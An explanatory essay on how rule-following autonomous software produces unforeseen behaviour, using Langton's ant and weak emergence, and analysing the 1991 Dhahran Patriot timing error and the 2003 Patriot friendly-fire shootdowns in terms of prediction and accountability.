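# Preprogrammed and emergent behaviour in autonomous software: prediction and responsibility in autonomous weapons

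## How software can follow its rules exactly and still surprise its makers

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. This definition covers both a missile battery that uses a few numerical thresholds and a drone that carries a trained neural network. A weapon can meet it without learning or reasoning in any advanced sense.

Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. For an autonomous weapon, that person or body may be a commander, an engineer, a manufacturer or a state. Because a machine cannot hold this duty even when it causes a death, much of the argument about these weapons concerns what their makers and users could have known.

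A computer executes only the instructions in its program, and people either wrote those instructions or set up the training that produced them. Yet engineers regularly see their programs do things they neither wanted nor expected, and when they check the code afterwards, they often find that the machine executed every instruction correctly. These facts seem to conflict only because people use "programmed" to mean deterministic, predictable and intended all at once, and so assume that somebody put the behaviour there and could have foreseen it.

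A program is deterministic if the same starting state and the same inputs always give the same result. Its behaviour is predictable if someone can say in advance, with the time and information available, what it will do, and intended if its makers wanted it. A program can have some of these properties and lack others. Old accounting programs that stored the year as two digits were deterministic, and programmers could predict long beforehand that they would go wrong in 2000, but nobody intended the errors. A lottery machine that draws its numbers from electronic noise is neither deterministic nor predictable, yet it works as its makers intended. A chess program with fixed settings may be deterministic and still beat its own programmer, who wanted it to win but could not have predicted its moves.

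Determinism is a property of the program alone, but predictability also depends on who is predicting and how long they have. An engineer with a simulator and a week may foresee behaviour that an operator with ten seconds cannot.

### Turing's reply to Lovelace

In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could not originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered several versions of this claim, including that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him. He would work out what to expect in a hurry, assume that two voltages were equal, forget that he had assumed it, and then be surprised by the result.

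Described that way, the surprise shows only carelessness, as Turing admitted. But he traced the objection to the assumption that as soon as a mind has a fact, it has all the consequences of that fact, a mistake he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to make. A person can know every rule in a program and still not know what the rules will produce together, because someone has to work that out.

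Turing also described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage, took in a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a number not yet tried. This challenge was for an outsider who sees only inputs and outputs. Turing had the program and could have worked through it himself, so the example leaves open whether someone who has all the rules and makes no mistakes can still be surprised.

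### Two rules and ten thousand steps

Langton's ant, which Christopher Langton introduced in 1986, is a convenient test because the whole program fits in two sentences. The "ant" is a marker that stands on one square of an endless grid of white and black squares and faces north, east, south or west. It turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then flips the square's colour and moves one square forward.

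The board starts all white, with the ant at (0, 0) facing north. The first coordinate is the number of squares east of the starting point, and the second is the number north.

| Step | Square | Colour found | Turn | New heading | Colour left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | white | right | east | black |
| 2 | (1, 0) | white | right | south | black |
| 3 | (1, −1) | white | right | west | black |
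| 4 | (0, −1) | white | right | north | black |
| 5 | (0, 0) | black | left | west | white |
| 6 | (−1, 0) | white | right | north | black |
| 7 | (−1, 1) | white | right | east | black |
| 8 | (0, 1) | white | right | south | black |

Four right turns take the ant round a small block and back to its starting square. That square is now black, so the ant makes its first left turn. After step 8 the ant is back on the starting square, facing south. Six black squares surround a white centre, and the pattern looks the same when rotated 180 degrees.

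*How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (Etse, 2026) describes three phases in the ant's behaviour. The pattern it makes is symmetrical for about 500 steps, then appears erratic until around step 10,000. The ant then suddenly begins repeating a cycle of 104 steps, each cycle moving it two squares along each axis, so that it travels away along a diagonal for ever. Researchers call this pattern the highway, and neither of the ant's two rules specifies the diagonal or the 104-step cycle.

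Small changes to the starting grid can also greatly change when the highway begins, even though the rules stay the same. According to *Ants on the highway* (2024), with one black square close to the ant at the start, the wait varies mostly between 1,000 and 100,000 steps.

Every simulation so far from a finite starting pattern has ended in the highway, but Etse reports that nobody has proved that this must happen. Gajardo, Moreira and Goles (2002), in *Complexity of Langton's Ant*, point out that if it were proved, anyone with a question about the ant could run it until the highway appears and work out the answer from there. Once the ant is on the highway, one division and one multiplication are enough to predict how far it will travel. In 1,040,000 further steps, for example, it completes 10,000 cycles and ends up 20,000 squares further along each axis. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut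 for the erratic stretch before the highway, so finding out what the ant does there means running it.

### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau defined this situation in *Weak Emergence* (1997). His definition concerns a system made of small parts, whose states change from one moment to the next according to a rule called the microdynamic. A large-scale state of the system, made up entirely of the states of its parts, is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the microdynamic and the system's external conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rule repeatedly and observing the result. In a closed deterministic system, the only external condition is the starting state.

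Bedau's own example is the Game of Life, which is also played on a grid of squares. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three are. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, throws off debris in all directions. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run the game and watch. It settles after 1,103 steps, inside an area of 51 by 109 cells.

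Bedau contrasted weak emergence with a stronger notion, in which the whole has a causal power over its parts that does not come from the parts. He found it uncomfortably like magic. Software's behaviour can be explained without the stronger notion. In the Game of Life, for example, every state follows from the state before it.

Philosophers disagree about whether the definition describes the system or only our ignorance of it. Bedau meant it to describe the system. He wrote that a calculator of unlimited power would be faster than we are but would still need to simulate. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* records the objection, made by Wilson in 2013 among others, that a notion based on what one can or cannot derive can only be about knowledge, and offers an interpretation meant to avoid this problem. Huneman (2008), in *Emergence Made Ontological?*, takes a similar approach by defining emergence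 as the incompressibility of a simulation. He argues that whether a shorter computation exists is a fact about the process and does not depend on anyone's cognitive abilities.

Huneman's answer seems right, but it leaves a practical difficulty that Bedau acknowledged: generally, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. Claims of weak emergence rest on people having looked for a shortcut and not found one, so a better analysis could overturn any of them. Whether an undiscovered shortcut exists makes little difference to an engineer with a deadline, because she can't use it.

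Even when behaviour is weakly emergent, it may be possible to predict how often it will occur. In the Game of Life, a "glider" is a small pattern that travels across the grid. For most starting patterns, the only way to tell whether a glider will soon appear is to run the game. Over a large number of random starts, however, the share that produce a glider settles at a stable figure, which Bedau counts as a small probabilistic law of the system. Someone can therefore know quite accurately how often something happens without knowing whether it will happen next time. Much of what engineers know about complicated software is of this kind.

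The ant and the Game of Life are also easier to predict than any weapon in one respect, because they are closed systems that receive no input after they start. A weapon takes in radar echoes, camera images and radio signals for as long as it operates. Bedau notes that predicting an open system requires knowing in advance everything that will come in from outside. Even with a perfect simulator of the weapon, a developer would still have to guess what inputs it will receive.

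### Layers

A layer is a part of a software system that takes another part's output as its input. Robots did not always have layers. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) trace the change through two machines. The wheeled "tortoises" that the physiologist W. Grey Walter built in 1950 were reactive, meaning that a stimulus such as light directly produced a movement. In Shakey, a robot built at Stanford in 1969, the sensors fed a planning program, which drove the motors. Engineers called this arrangement sense-plan-act. It made far more elaborate behaviour possible, but the later layers have access to the world only through the description that the earlier layers produce.

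Targeting software follows the same scheme. Seixas-Nunes, in *The Legality and Accountability of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides it into three algorithms, which assess the situation, select a target and manage the attack. A slightly finer division, into five layers, shows more clearly where problems can arise. The example used here is an invented and much simplified air-defence weapon.

- Sensing: a radar reports the position of each object once a second. Its specification allows it to miss an object in one sweep out of twenty.
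- Tracking: this layer joins successive reports into tracks. It attaches to each track the nearest new report within 500 metres, and divides distance by time to get a speed.
- Classification: anything faster than 400 metres a second gets the label "missile".
- Engagement rules: if a missile is heading for the base, order fire.
- Firing: launch an interceptor within two seconds of the order.

Two friendly aircraft fly towards the base at 200 metres a second, one 250 metres ahead of the other. The leader is lower and a ridge hides it, so the radar has been following only the second aircraft. Then the leader climbs into view, and in the same sweep the radar happens to miss the second aircraft. The tracking layer receives one new report, 450 metres from the last position on the second aircraft's track, and attaches it to that track. The track now shows a speed of 450 metres a second, so the classification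 layer labels it a missile, the engagement rules produce an order, and the interceptor launches. One second later the radar detects both aircraft. The second aircraft is now closer to the last position on the track, 50 metres away, so the tracking layer attaches its report and the speed falls to 50 metres a second. That is far too slow for a missile, but no layer is designed to cancel an order.

Every layer met its specification. The radar's misses stayed within the allowed limit, the tracking layer attached the nearest report as specified, and the classification layer gave the correct result for the speed it received. The failure occurred because the classification layer always treats the tracking layer's figure as a true speed, when it is one only if both reports came from the same object. No layer's specification included the most important requirement, which was not to shoot at one's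 own aircraft.

This behaviour is emergent in an ordinary engineering sense, because it arises from how the parts interact and nobody wrote any single part to produce it. It is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, since deriving it took one paragraph and no simulation. Anyone who had both specifications and thought to ask about aircraft in formation could have found it. Rule-following software can therefore surprise its makers in at least two ways. Working out what the rules lead to may take so many steps that the only way to do it is to run the program, as with the ant. Or it may take only a few steps, but nobody has considered the relevant rules together.

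Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently than its designers intended, from "errors of conclusion", which can arise only when people attach a meaning to the machine's output. The hypothetical weapon made an error of conclusion. It worked as designed, and its label "missile" was false only because people use that word for something in the sky.

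Seixas-Nunes makes a related legal distinction between malfunctions, which are technical failures; accidents, which result from human fault, for instance in design, programming or maintenance; and errors, in which the system misreads its data and no person is at fault. The two aircraft fit these categories badly. Whoever wrote the tracking specification left out a case, which looks like fault, but it was fault only if that person could reasonably have been expected to think of it. Lawyers and philosophers discuss the possibility that nobody is responsible as the responsibility gap.

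### Programs that no one person knows

Lin and colleagues describe the belief that robots will do only what we have programmed them to do as a leftover from a time when one person could write and understand a whole program. Teams now write programs with millions of lines of code, and no member knows all of it. Parts of a program may interact in ways that nobody expected or tested. They therefore conclude that no individual can predict the effect of a given command "with absolute certainty".

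Read literally, this claim is modest and surely correct, since no individual has absolute certainty about a bridge either. Lin and colleagues do not measure how often large programs surprise the people who maintain them. Their argument does not rule out that a team could pool what its members know and predict well enough for the purpose, though it does explain why pooling is hard. Suppose each of the five layers above can be in 20 distinguishable conditions. Testing the layers one at a time takes 100 tests, but testing every combination takes 20⁵, or 3.2 million.

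They also write that emergent behaviours may arise "out of sheer complexity", but the ant shows that small programs can be hard to predict too. It has two rules, and any reader of this page knows its whole program, yet it is hard to predict because each step changes the board on which later steps depend. Size adds to the difficulty in real software, mostly because knowledge of the program is divided among many people.

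### Written rules and learned rules

A programmed norm is a rule fixed in the software that determines what the software does in a given state. The 400-metre threshold is a norm written by hand. Somebody chose the number, so a reviewer can find the line of code that sets it, and a lawyer can ask why it was not 500.

To create a learned norm, developers collect examples, such as correctly labelled radar tracks, and run a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's labels mostly agree with the examples. The program then uses those numbers in place of the threshold. No line in the program defines what counts as a missile, and a reader can learn very little by inspecting the numbers one by one. The developers choose the examples and the measure of success, but the training procedure produces the norm.

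Turing noted that a learning machine seems paradoxical, because its rules change even though they are supposed to describe completely how it will react. He explained that the rules of the learning process stay the same, while the rules that learning changes are more modest and hold only for a time. He compared this arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. He added that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it, though still able to some extent to predict what it does.

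Lin and colleagues are more pessimistic. They think we cannot predict with reasonable certainty what a robot will learn, since if we could, we would program it that way from the start. But a developer may be confident that a trained classifier will tell helicopters from jets in clear weather without being able to write down how it does so. Turing allowed for this kind of partial prediction. The argument is stronger for unusual inputs. If a threshold is written by hand, a developer can read the rule to see what happens at 450 metres a second, even if its author never considered that speed. If the rule is learned, the developer usually has to test that case.

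Learning does not by itself make a program indeterministic, although people often speak as if it did. Seixas-Nunes, for instance, describes a shift from "inbuilt deterministic algorithms" to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers of calculation. If developers freeze the network's numbers after training and install the result, the program can still be as deterministic as the ant. A weapon that goes on learning in the field may also have a deterministic update rule, but every input changes its state, so the program in use is no longer quite the one its makers tested.

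### Real indeterminism

Some software gives different results from the same state and inputs, most often because of timing. Suppose the tracking layer stores a new altitude and then, a few microseconds later, a new speed, while the classification layer runs as a separate process and reads both. If the classification layer reads between the two writes, it combines the new altitude with the old speed. Whether that happens depends on how the operating system allocates processor time at that instant, so two runs on identical data can differ.

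Arithmetic on parallel processors can have the same effect. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If it keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. When several processors each compute part of a sum and the parts are added in the order they finish, the last digit can vary from run to run, and a value close to a threshold may fall on either side of it. Hardware faults and deliberate random draws can also make results vary.

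Software can surprise its makers even when timing, rounding and chance play no part. They play none in the ant, and the invented weapon would shoot at the same aircraft every time the same sweeps were repeated. Bedau's definition also covers indeterministic systems, because it counts each chance event as an external condition that a simulation has to take as given.

Indeterminism matters more after the event. Etse notes that the rules of Langton's ant are reversible, so one can compute every earlier board from the present one. But ordinary software overwrites its memory as it runs, and investigators can recover its past only from the logs that somebody decided to keep. With the code, the starting state and a complete log of inputs, an investigator can replay a deterministic failure repeatedly. If a clash of timing between two processes caused the failure, the replay may well run without it,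 and whoever must explain the outcome may be unable to reproduce it.

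## Dhahran, 1991: a rounding error that grew while a Patriot battery ran

At 8.32 pm on 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a warehouse near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that housed newly arrived US soldiers. It killed 28 of them and injured about 100. No other incident in the war caused more US combat casualties, according to the Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*. Two batteries of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, had the Scud within range, but one was out of action and the other, Alpha Battery, launched no missiles although it was running.

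The main official account of the failure is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO staff interviewed the officials who maintained the Patriot's software and checked the Army's explanation against the tracking and engagement programs.

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station, eight launchers and communications equipment. A single computer of 1970s design handles both tracking and interception. Saǧlam (2016) explains in *Deadly Round-Off Error* that the control station has a manual mode and an automatic mode, in which the battery starts engagements itself, following rules about which areas to defend. In automatic mode, the battery is an autonomous weapon as defined above. At Dhahran, either mode would have had the same result, because the computer never confirmed that there was a target.

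### How the battery confirmed a target

Before the battery could engage a Scud, its radar had to find the missile twice.

1. The radar searches the sky and detects an object with the characteristics of a Scud.
2. The computer takes the object's velocity and the time of the last detection, and calculates where the object should appear next. The area around that point is the range gate.
3. The radar then processes only the echoes from inside the gate. If the object is there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and goes on tracking it. If the gate is empty, the computer discards the first detection as false.
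4. If the confirmed Scud is within firing range, the battery can launch.

The rule in step 3 is a reasonable programmed norm because it keeps stray echoes from triggering a launch, but it works only if step 2 has put the gate in the right place. Alpha Battery's radar detected the Scud, then searched the wrong area for it and found nothing. Saǧlam reports that the operators were expecting the missile because a unit further forward had tracked it on its way to Dhahran, but their screens showed no sign of it.

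### One tenth of a second in binary

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second since the computer had started and stored the count as a whole number. To predict a position, the computer needed the time in seconds, so it multiplied the count by 1/10. In binary, the digits of 1/10 (0.0001100110011…) never end, just as those of 1/3 never end in decimal. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were 24 bits long, so it kept 23 binary digits after the point and dropped the rest.

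Twenty-three binary digits divide a second into 8,388,608 equal parts. A tenth of a second is 838,860.8 of those parts, but the register held 838,860. The missing 0.8 of a part is about 0.000000095 seconds, and the computer lost that much with every tick of the clock. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3,600,000 times, so the converted time fell behind by about 0.34 seconds.

Strictly speaking, the computer truncated the number instead of rounding it. An exercise in *Floating-Point Arithmetic & the Patriot Missile Failure* (2023) shows that rounding to the nearest part would have stored 838,861 and cut the error by three quarters, to about 0.086 seconds after 100 hours.

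GAO calculated how far the error would move the range gate away from a Scud:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials at the Patriot Project Office, the Army office in Huntsville, Alabama, that maintained the software, told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent. Israeli data showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it reaches 50 percent after about 20 hours and 250 percent after 100 hours. Even with correct rounding, the shift would have reached 50 percent after about 80 hours, so Alpha Battery would still have missed the Scud.

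The distances in the table do not match the Scud speed that GAO gives elsewhere in the same report, which is 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres a second. At that speed a missile travels about 575 metres in 0.3433 seconds, not 687. Dividing the table's distances by its times gives about 2,000 metres a second, and GAO does not explain the higher figure. Iraq was firing the Al-Hussein, a lengthened Scud that re-entered the atmosphere considerably faster than the standard missile, according to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999). Saǧlam gives 2,012 metres a second as a Scud's top speed, so the table may assume a missile near its fastest. The discrepancy does not affect the 20-hour limit, which comes from the percentages.

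### Why the errors stopped cancelling

A slow clock does not by itself explain the failure. To predict where a missile will be, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since the system was switched on. The computer scientist Robert Skeel raised this objection in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a few months after the GAO report.

Suppose the battery has been running for 100 hours and sends two pulses one second apart. The clock reads 3,600,000 at the first and 3,600,010 at the second. Multiplying by the truncated tenth gives 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567 seconds. Each time is a third of a second too low, but the difference between them is correct to about a millionth of a second. A Scud travels two millimetres in that time. The difference would be just as accurate after 1,000 hours.

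Skeel learned on further inquiry that programmers had changed the software, which was about 20 years old, several times during the Gulf conflict to cope with the high speed of ballistic missiles. At least one change added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. As a result, the computer subtracted a time produced by the old conversion from one produced by the new. In the example, the second pulse now gets the correct time of 360,001.0000 seconds, while the first still gets 359,999.6567. The computer therefore calculates an interval of 1.3433 seconds and, on GAO's figures, places the gate 687 metres too far along the missile's path.

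The evidence for this step is weaker than the evidence for the arithmetic, because Skeel does not name his informants and GAO's report does not mention the partial change. But the Israeli data support it. If every conversion had contained the same error, the gate would have stayed in place however long the battery ran, and the Israelis found that it moved.

Skeel's account also explains why the Patriot used the time since start-up, a question that *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) takes from a discussion among safety engineers. The Patriot needed only an interval, but it calculated this by converting two large whole-number counts into times and subtracting one time from the other. If the programmers had subtracted the counts first and then converted the result, the truncated tenth would have done no harm.

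The battery could have tracked the Scud if the program had used either conversion throughout. It failed because the better one had been installed in only some places. Like the invented air-defence weapon described earlier, the Patriot followed its rules exactly, and its behaviour arose from two parts that nobody had considered together. That behaviour was also deterministic and can be derived in a few lines of arithmetic.

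Finding those lines was harder, because the program had more than a million lines of code, Saǧlam reports, and the programmers were working fast. The commander of the US Patriot crews in Israel said that wartime changes made in two weeks would normally have taken two years. A short test would probably have missed the problem, because after an hour the gate is off by only seven metres. After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other difficulties.

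### From hours in Europe to days in Saudi Arabia

The Patriot was designed for a war in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to 1,500 miles an hour. Its batteries were expected to keep moving to avoid detection and to operate for only a few hours in one place. In the late 1980s the Army adapted the system to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, and in the Gulf it put batteries in fixed positions to guard airfields, ports and cities. The targets there were two and a half times as fast, and Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours when the Scud arrived.

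Both changes mattered because the gate's shift is proportional to both the target's speed and the running time. Even with the mismatched conversions, a battery that had run for four hours would have misplaced the gate by only about nine metres for an aircraft flying at 1,500 miles an hour. The shift at Dhahran was about 75 times as large.

Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Crews usually switched it off briefly after several hours, according to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), but nobody then understood that running it for long periods without a break could affect tracking. Ladkin points out that GAO mentions no limit on running time in the system's requirements, and if there was none, a crew that left its computer on for four days broke no rule.

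### The warning and the tape

The Patriot Project Office received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Officials confirmed the loss of accuracy, corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. But they regarded the Israeli experience as unusual because they assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. GAO found that they did not use the data to calculate when the system would stop tracking, which would have taken one multiplication and one division once they knew the 50 percent limit.

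On 21 February the office warned Patriot users in a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate. It promised a software change but did not define "very long". Officials told GAO that they had presumed users would not run the batteries long enough for tracking to fail, and so saw no need for more detail. This reasoning is hard to defend, because it relied on the crews to stay within a limit that they had not been told about and the office had not calculated.

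Alpha Battery's last continuous run must have begun at about the time of that message. The battery would have passed 20 hours of running on 22 February and, by GAO's figures, could not have tracked a Scud for roughly the next 80 hours. A message that gave the 20-hour limit, or told crews to restart the system once a day at a safe moment, would have helped them more than the new software.

The Seattle Times reports instead that the Army sent operators no alert. GAO's account is later and gives the message's date and contents, so it is probably more reliable on this point. The difference matters little in practice, because the message gave crews no figure to act on.

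The software, carried on tape, reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February and Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Saǧlam notes that it did not have the highest delivery priority. Army officials blamed the delay on the time needed to arrange air and ground transport in wartime.

### Who answered for it

The first official explanations did not mention software. According to the Department of Defense, officials at a press briefing two days after the attack attributed the failure to the warehouse's location and the path of debris from a disintegrating Scud. A senior officer later said that the missile had been tumbling and so fell outside the system's parameters. In May the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* relayed a report that Army investigators blamed the computer. The Army's public statement in June did not mention that a brief shutdown might have prevented the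 failure. That became public in August, after the Associated Press obtained internal documents under the Freedom of Information Act.

The Army's investigators said the software error was the most likely cause, but that they would never know the exact cause. They had no recording of the incident because the Patriot lacked a built-in data recorder and US commanders had decided not to attach portable ones, fearing that they might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and the shift was discovered from their data. The Patriot office also took part in the Army's investigation, so the people who had sent the vague warning were helping to explain its consequences, which makes GAO's independent check of the code more important.

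GAO did not name any individual as responsible, and Congress had not asked it to. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* found no fault with the crews but criticised the government and Raytheon, the manufacturer, for exaggerating the Patriot's success. Neither body reported that anyone had been disciplined over Dhahran.

The soldiers' families had little chance of getting an answer in court. US courts do not allow service members to sue the government over injuries "incident to service". The Los Angeles Times' *Court Again Rejects Suits Over Servicemen's Deaths* had described this rule weeks before the attack. A claim against Raytheon would have faced other obstacles. Contractors can argue that federal law bars claims arising from combat, although courts disagree about how far this protection extends, according to the Congressional Research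 Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*.

Anyone assigning blame would also have had to show that a working battery would have saved the soldiers. The Army told Congress in 1992 that Patriots had hit 70 percent of the Scuds they engaged in Saudi Arabia, but it had high confidence in the destruction of only 25 percent of the warheads engaged across the whole war. The House committee thought the evidence supported 9 percent at most, and doubted even those. The software error took away the chance that the battery would intercept the Scud, but nobody has established how large that chance was.

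## Iraq, 2003: Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft

In the first two weeks of the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The batteries had fired at missiles that did not exist, the opposite of the error at Dhahran, where a Patriot computer discarded a real missile as a false detection.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the main fighting, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two, or 18 percent, against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

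### The loss of ZG710

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 2.48 am local time on 23 March, as the pilot began to descend, a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry and lists eight contributory factors.

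The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar began to track the Tornado. The problem began in the classification layer, which compared the track with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles, weapons that threaten the battery itself because they home in on radar transmissions. The criteria covered the flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The board called them "very broad" because they were meant to fit the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. As ZG710 descended towards its base, its flight profile met the criteria, and a symbol on the crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Nothing in the board's published findings suggests that the radar got the aircraft's position or speed wrong.

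The computer had applied its criteria exactly as written. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria make a battery less likely to overlook a real anti-radiation missile, which could destroy its radar and kill its crew. But they also produce more false alarms, especially near a busy friendly air base.

IFF should have caught the mistake. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two IFF codes, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. The battery's equipment was working, but its Mode 4 challenge got no reply. The ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before take-off and found no fault. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no fault either, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge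 during the mission. It concluded that the most likely explanation was a kind of power failure that might give no warning in the cockpit. The crew could follow the procedures for flying with a broken IFF only if they knew it was broken.

The Patriot's criteria did not distinguish a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder from an anti-radiation missile, because neither responds to an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge.

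The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, which in the board's view made the accident more likely. But the codes could have made a difference only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1 after the power failure, and the ministry does not say which modes the failure affected.

The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no shared picture of the aircraft around them. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that software was choosing targets. The board suspected that the missing links also explained the missing Mode 1 codes. The late shipment may therefore have removed two safeguards that appear to be independent.

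Patriots had no air-defence role in this war, according to the Defense Science Board, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Once the software had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire without asking anyone. The RAF board concluded that these rules were not robust enough to protect a mislabelled friendly aircraft.

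The crew then launched. The Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats, with little on Iraq's weapons or how to recognise a false alarm. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. Neither he nor the ministry explains when the count begins, so the two figures may measure different intervals. The difference affects how one judges the crew, because in a minute they might have waited to see what the track did next, but in ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject the label.

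By the definition used here, the battery did not act as an autonomous weapon that night, because people decided to fire. However, almost all of their information came from the software. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that when a crew lacks proper training, the system it supervises becomes "a de facto fully automated system".

### The F/A-18 and the order to make ready

After the loss of ZG710, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley writes that batteries left the computer in automatic mode, in which it starts engagements itself, but switched their launchers to standby. The computer could then fire only after somebody returned a launcher to ready.

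On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, was returning from a mission in his F/A-18 near Karbala. UPI (2003) reported that he had named American Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns in his last e-mail home. A Patriot computer showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radar. The tactical director, who supervised the batteries from battalion level, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the computers were in automatic mode, and only the launchers' standby status had been preventing a launch. Once the launchers were brought to ready, the first available one fired.

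The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that switches on its own seeker as it approaches the target. In Hawley's reconstruction, the seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and picked up White's jet, which happened to be nearby.

According to Hawley's later and fuller account, the Patriot's computer never classified the F/A-18. It applied its criteria to a track that did not correspond to any real object, and the interceptor found the aircraft afterwards. This differs from the usual short description, which Hawley himself used in 2007, that the Patriot classified the jet as a ballistic missile. On the later account, the case is a clearer example of emergent behaviour than ZG710, because automatic mode, the standby setting and the seeker each worked as designed, and the person who gave the order did not know, or did not remember, what "ready" would do in combination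 with the other settings. The standby setting was meant to prevent another accident like the first.

Hawley published this account 14 years after the event and presents the last step partly as his own belief. The Defense Science Board, whose full report is secret, noted that investigators often lacked the data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get that permission, but Iraq launched no more that the Patriots had to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

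### What the tests had shown

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how operators could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted to know how the Army had got to the point where the two incidents were almost inevitable, rather than have them reconstructed again. Hawley and his colleagues spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing specialists and watching crews train.

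Hawley's most important finding is that a series of Army tests before the war had shown that the Patriot's automated logic could misclassify what it was tracking. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and operator training and battle procedures did not include information about it. The developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could. Meanwhile, the Army was teaching the same operators to trust the system without question.

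Psychologists call the crews' part in this automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on an automated system that makes people monitor it less and follow its recommendations too readily. Hawley thinks it contributed to both shootdowns. The term only partly fits the ZG710 case, because it best describes an operator who ignores evidence against the machine's answer, and this crew had very little evidence of any kind. Hawley also warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had trained them to do. He traces the problem to designers who automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to people without checking whether people could do them.

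One reason the test results did not change the training was administrative. When an Army test reveals a fault in equipment or software, the programme manager must submit a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator follows its progress. Hawley found no equivalent process for training. During a later test, in 2006, the evaluator concluded that it could inform the commands responsible for training about a problem but could not require them to produce a plan, or even to acknowledge the problem. Reviewers of earlier Patriot tests had often attributed operators' difficulties to isolated training problems that somebody could fix later, but in most cases nobody fixed them.

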